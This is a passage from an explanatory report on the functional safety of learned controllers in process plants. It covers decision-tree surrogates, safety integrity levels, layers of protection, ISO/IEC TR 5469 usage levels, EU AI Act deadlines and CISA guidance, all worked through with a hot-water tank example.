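An engineer can also train a *decision tree*, a short list of if-then rules, to imitate the neural network. The network runs in simulation, and the tree learns from the recorded states and commands. For the tank, a tree might have four rules:

| Temperature | Heater command | Highest next temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80 °C | 1 | 82 °C |
| 80 to 82 °C | 0.4 | 82.8 °C |
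| 82 to 84 °C | 0.2 | 84.4 °C |
| 84 to 85 °C | 0 | 85 °C |

The last column proves that the upper limit holds for any demand. Interval arithmetic gives no false alarm here because the command is constant within each rule. An operator can also read the rules and object to any that make no sense.

The proof, however, covers only the tree, so it applies to the plant only if the plant runs the tree instead of the network. A network that agrees with the tree in 99% of steps still disagrees about five times a day, perhaps in the unusual states that matter most.

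A decision tree may lose some of the network's savings, and a plant with many interacting variables may need a tree too large to read. But in Ruddick and colleagues' household trial, the learned decision tree did better than the RL policy on both the grid limit and cost, so a tree is worth testing before anyone tries to verify a large network.

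## What do safety standards and laws require?

Safety standards allow a learned controller to run a plant without proof that its policy is safe, provided that separate equipment can make the plant safe when the controller fails. That equipment must be reliable enough for how often the plant will need it, which may be more often if the policy operates close to a limit. International requirements for learned controllers that act as the safety equipment themselves were still in draft in mid-2026. The EU's AI Act will add legal duties for some AI in energy and water supply, but not before December 2027.

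### Safety integrity levels

*Functional safety* is the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to safety instrumented systems in process plants. Regulators rely on both standards, although neither is a law. In its *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, HSE expects major-hazard sites in Britain to describe their measures in terms of IEC 61511 or an equivalent, which may be a company's own standard.

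The work starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers list the ways the plant could harm someone, estimate how often each could happen and how bad it would be, and compare the result with the risk the owner can tolerate. If the risk is too high, *safety functions* must reduce it to a tolerable level. For the tank, overheating is one hazard, and the trip at 95 °C is the safety function.

A *safety integrity level* (SIL) specifies how reliable a safety function must be. If the plant needs the function at most once a year, the measure is the probability that the function fails when needed. If the plant needs it more often or all the time, the measure is the rate of dangerous failures.

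| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each level also comes with design rules, because hardware and software fail differently. A relay fails at random times, so a second relay helps. A software error is a *systematic failure*, which recurs whenever the same conditions do and goes away only when someone changes the design. A policy's mistakes are also systematic. If a neural network commands full power at 94 °C, a second copy will do the same.

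### Layers of protection

Plants usually have several layers of protection against a hazard, and engineers multiply the layers' failure probabilities. The calculation starts with the ordinary control system. Britain's Health and Safety Executive does not let a plant claim that this system fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in 11 years, unless the owner builds it to the safety standard.

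Suppose the tank's owner accepts dangerous overheating once in 10,000 years. If the trip is the only protection, it must fail no more than once in about 880 demands, which is near the strict end of SIL 2. If operators also respond correctly to an alarm nine times in ten, the trip can be allowed to fail once in about 88 demands, and SIL 1 is enough.

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the alarm reads the same thermometer as the controller and that thermometer sticks at 60 °C, the tank overheats and the alarm doesn't sound. HSE therefore expects engineers to account for everything the layers share, including sensors, wiring, power supplies and maintenance staff.

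HSE also counts a control system failure as part of the hazard's cause, and gives the control system no credit as protection. A safety filter, as described earlier, is part of the control system if it runs on the policy's computer and uses the policy's thermometer, so it does not count as a protection layer, even with a mathematical proof. It can still reduce how often the trip has to act. To count as a layer, it would need its own sensor, hardware and means of cutting the power, and its designers would have to follow the standard.

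### Optimising, causing demands and protecting

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is the main international document on AI in this field. The version adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards sorts uses of AI by their effect on safety functions.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| D | No effect on any safety function, because of separation and limits on its behaviour | A policy that chooses when to buy heat, behind limits it cannot override |
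| C | Indirect effect, such as changing how often a safety system has to act | A policy that sets the heater command |
| B | Used only to develop a safety function | An RL program that searches for a good trip setting |
| A | Part of the safety function or its diagnostics | A neural network that decides when to cut the power |

Most of the learned controllers described here belong at level C, because a bad command to a valve or heater can create a demand on the safety system. The classification allows AI to keep learning in service only at level D. ISO/IEC explains that a system that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. A fixed policy like the one at Yokkaichi therefore fits level C better than one that keeps learning, like the one in the household trial.

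The effect of a higher demand rate is easy to calculate. Suppose the tank's trip develops a hidden dangerous fault once in 500 years on average (λ = 0.002 per year), and only a test reveals it. If there are D demands a year at random times and T years between tests, dangerous overheating happens about

λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT)]

times a year. The part in square brackets is the chance that a demand arrives after the fault but before the next test.

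| Demands on the trip | Overheating with one test a year | Overheating with ten tests a year |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 11 years | Once in 11,800 years | Once in 115,000 years |
| Once a year | Once in 1,360 years | Once in 10,300 years |
| Once a month | Once in 550 years | Once in 1,200 years |

The first row uses the lowest failure rate that HSE allows for ordinary control. HSE wants evidence for any claimed rate, from operating experience in a similar application, reliability analysis or industry data. A new policy has little such evidence. On statistics alone, three years without a dangerous failure would support only a claim of less than about one failure a year, which is the rate used in the second row. At that rate, the trip misses the owner's target if it is tested annually but meets it if it is tested every five weeks. The five-week interval agrees with HSE's rule of thumb that the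 time between tests should be about a tenth of the time between demands.

With monthly demands, neither test schedule is enough. The owner would need a SIL 3 trip or a policy that stays further from the limit. The cost of a better trip could therefore cancel out the saving from running closer to 85 °C.

TR 5469 also covers the supervisory functions that keep a policy in a safe region. It warns that a simple cap on the output can restrict a learned controller so much that its output merely follows the cap. For plants that respond slowly to commands, it recommends using barrier functions based on an invariant set to detect when a conventional controller should take over. This approach is similar to the Simplex design tested on the simulated microgrid.

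### A learned controller as the safety function

At level A, the policy itself would have to reach the required SIL. Testing could in principle show this for a simple function. To show with 95% confidence that a learned trip fails at most once in 100 demands, an engineer needs 299 realistic and independent demands without a failure. A change to the network would restart this count, as it does the count of operating hours.

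According to ISO/IEC, mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. TR 5469 therefore sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review under the existing standards.
- Class II needs extra requirements and methods, but engineers can identify them.
- Class III has no known set of methods that would reduce the risk enough.

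The report offers no accepted way to use Class III technology at levels A to C. The class depends on both how people made the model and how well they can analyse the finished version. The four-rule decision tree for the tank would probably fall into Class I, since anyone can check its rules. A small network with a verified safety property might fall into Class II. A large network that nobody can analyse would fall into Class III, although the software libraries that run it could still be Class I.

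KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety interests in standards work, objected to a draft of this classification in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* because the usage levels ignore the risk of the system as a whole. A policy controlling a hot-water tank and one controlling a reactor that could explode could both be at level C. The hazard analysis under IEC 61508 accounts for that difference, so the objection matters mainly if someone uses the levels without it.

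Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argued that the report's picture of AI does not fit adaptive feedback control. The wording Ladkin quotes describes a conventional algorithm that queries a model and outputs something like a prediction, whereas a controller outputs commands whose effects appear in its next measurements. In the text adopted in India, however, a model computes an output from its parameters and inputs, which describes a policy network reasonably well, and a later clause deals with control directly. Ladkin is right that the report contains only information and no requirements, but courts may still treat such a document as a sign of what the profession considers good practice.

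A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply the requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 covers AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled systems, and AI as a development tool. Engineers would use it together with the existing standards. Part 2 gives guidance, and Part 3 gives examples. The comment period on the draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026. DIRA's *ISO/IEC TS 22440*, a notice for a webinar on 30 June 2026, still described the specification as a draft that could change.

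Until the ISO and IEC specification on functional safety and AI is finished, a company that puts AI in a safety function has to justify that decision itself. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, expected that companies would have to explain why they took the risk, and that they might one day also have to explain why they had not used AI that could have prevented an accident.

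### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Its list of these systems, in Annex III, includes AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers will have to manage risks throughout a system's life, document its design, ensure that it logs events automatically and allows human oversight, and show that it is accurate and robust. Companies that use the systems will also have duties, such as monitoring them in operation.

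These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that this amending law took effect on 27 July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for Annex III systems. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

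It is less clear whether a learned controller is a safety component. The Act as adopted in 2024 includes any component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. For critical infrastructure, its preamble describes safety components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure.

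If the tank belonged to a district heating network, a learned trip would fit both the preamble and the definition. The policy that sets the heater would not fit the preamble, because the tank cannot run without a controller, but it might still fit the definition if its failure could scald someone. An owner with an independent trip could argue that a failure of the policy alone endangers nobody, so the functional safety analysis would also be evidence in the legal argument.

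The European Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the Omnibus also made technical and scope clarifications, so a supplier needs to check the amended definition before relying on the 2024 wording.

### Government guidance on operational technology

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA is the US cybersecurity agency, and operational technology means the computers and equipment that control physical processes. The agencies ask owners to understand the particular risks of AI, assess whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and safe ways to fail. The guidance is voluntary and, unlike IEC 61508, does not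 set failure rates.

Two of the risks CISA names apply directly to learned controllers. One is drift, where a process model becomes less accurate over time, as with the scaled heater. The other is that AI may lead to bypasses of safety processes. Suppose a policy trips the tank's heater so often that staff switch the trip off for a total of four days a year. The trip is then unavailable about 1% of the time, ten times the probability of failure from hidden faults alone when the trip is tested annually. HSE expects plants to authorise, record and review every such override.

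### Is an independent safety system enough?

Supporters of learned control can argue that, with an independent safety system in place, the quality of the policy affects only commercial performance. The layers calculation partly supports this argument, because it already assumes that ordinary control fails and works the same way for a neural network as for a PID loop. The plants at Yokkaichi and Fadhili kept their existing safety functions, and Yokogawa reported no problems at Yokkaichi. A learned controller that holds the process steadier than people did could also reduce how often the safety system has to act.

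The calculation holds only while the demand rate stays at or below the value the designers assumed. Counts of how often the trips acted at those plants would test this argument directly, but Yokogawa has not published them. In the household trial, the RL policy exceeded the grid limit by much more than the decision tree did behind the same filter, which gives some reason for concern. But that policy was still learning and its filter had a faulty model, so the result is weak evidence about a fixed policy that engineers have tested for a year.

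Shared equipment is a stronger objection, because it can defeat the safety system however rarely the policy makes mistakes. Suppose the tank's thermometer sticks at a low reading once in 50 years, and the policy then keeps heating the water. If the trip has its own thermometer and fails once in 1,000 demands, the water overheats once in 50,000 years, but if the trip shares the policy's thermometer, the water overheats once in 50 years. Conventional controllers have the same weakness, and in both cases the remedy is a second sensor for the trip. HSE also recommends comparing the two readings, which would reveal a stuck thermometer before the water got too hot.

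The final switch or valve needs as much attention as the sensor. HSE notes that actuators are often the least reliable part of a trip, and that a control valve may not shut off a flow completely. A learned controller can make this worse by wearing out the equipment. If the policy switches the heater through the same contactor that the trip uses, rapid switching could weld the contacts together, so that neither the policy nor the trip could turn the heater off. A separate contactor for the trip prevents this.

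Operators' loss of practice is harder to fix with equipment. The earlier tank calculation relied on operators responding correctly to an alarm nine times in ten. If years of automatic control raised their failure rate from 10% to 30%, dangerous overheating would become three times as frequent, even with the same trip and policy. TR 5469 warns that a human supervisor can add risk. It gives the example of a driver who takes over from a cautious automated car without noticing the ice on the road.

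Ladkin's evidence also comes from cars. In at least two fatal Tesla accidents, the automated system failed to recognise an obstacle and the driver did not react. These accidents may overstate the danger for slow plants, because a driver may have only a second or two to react, while the tank's operators would have over 20 minutes between an alarm at 80 °C and the hazard limit. A driver also has to notice the problem unaided, whereas an alarm alerts the operator. A plant could measure its own risk by running alarm drills before it introduces a policy and repeating them each year. If the results got worse, it could train the operators more or stop counting them as a layer of protection. On the tank, not counting them would require a SIL 2 trip instead of a SIL 1 trip.
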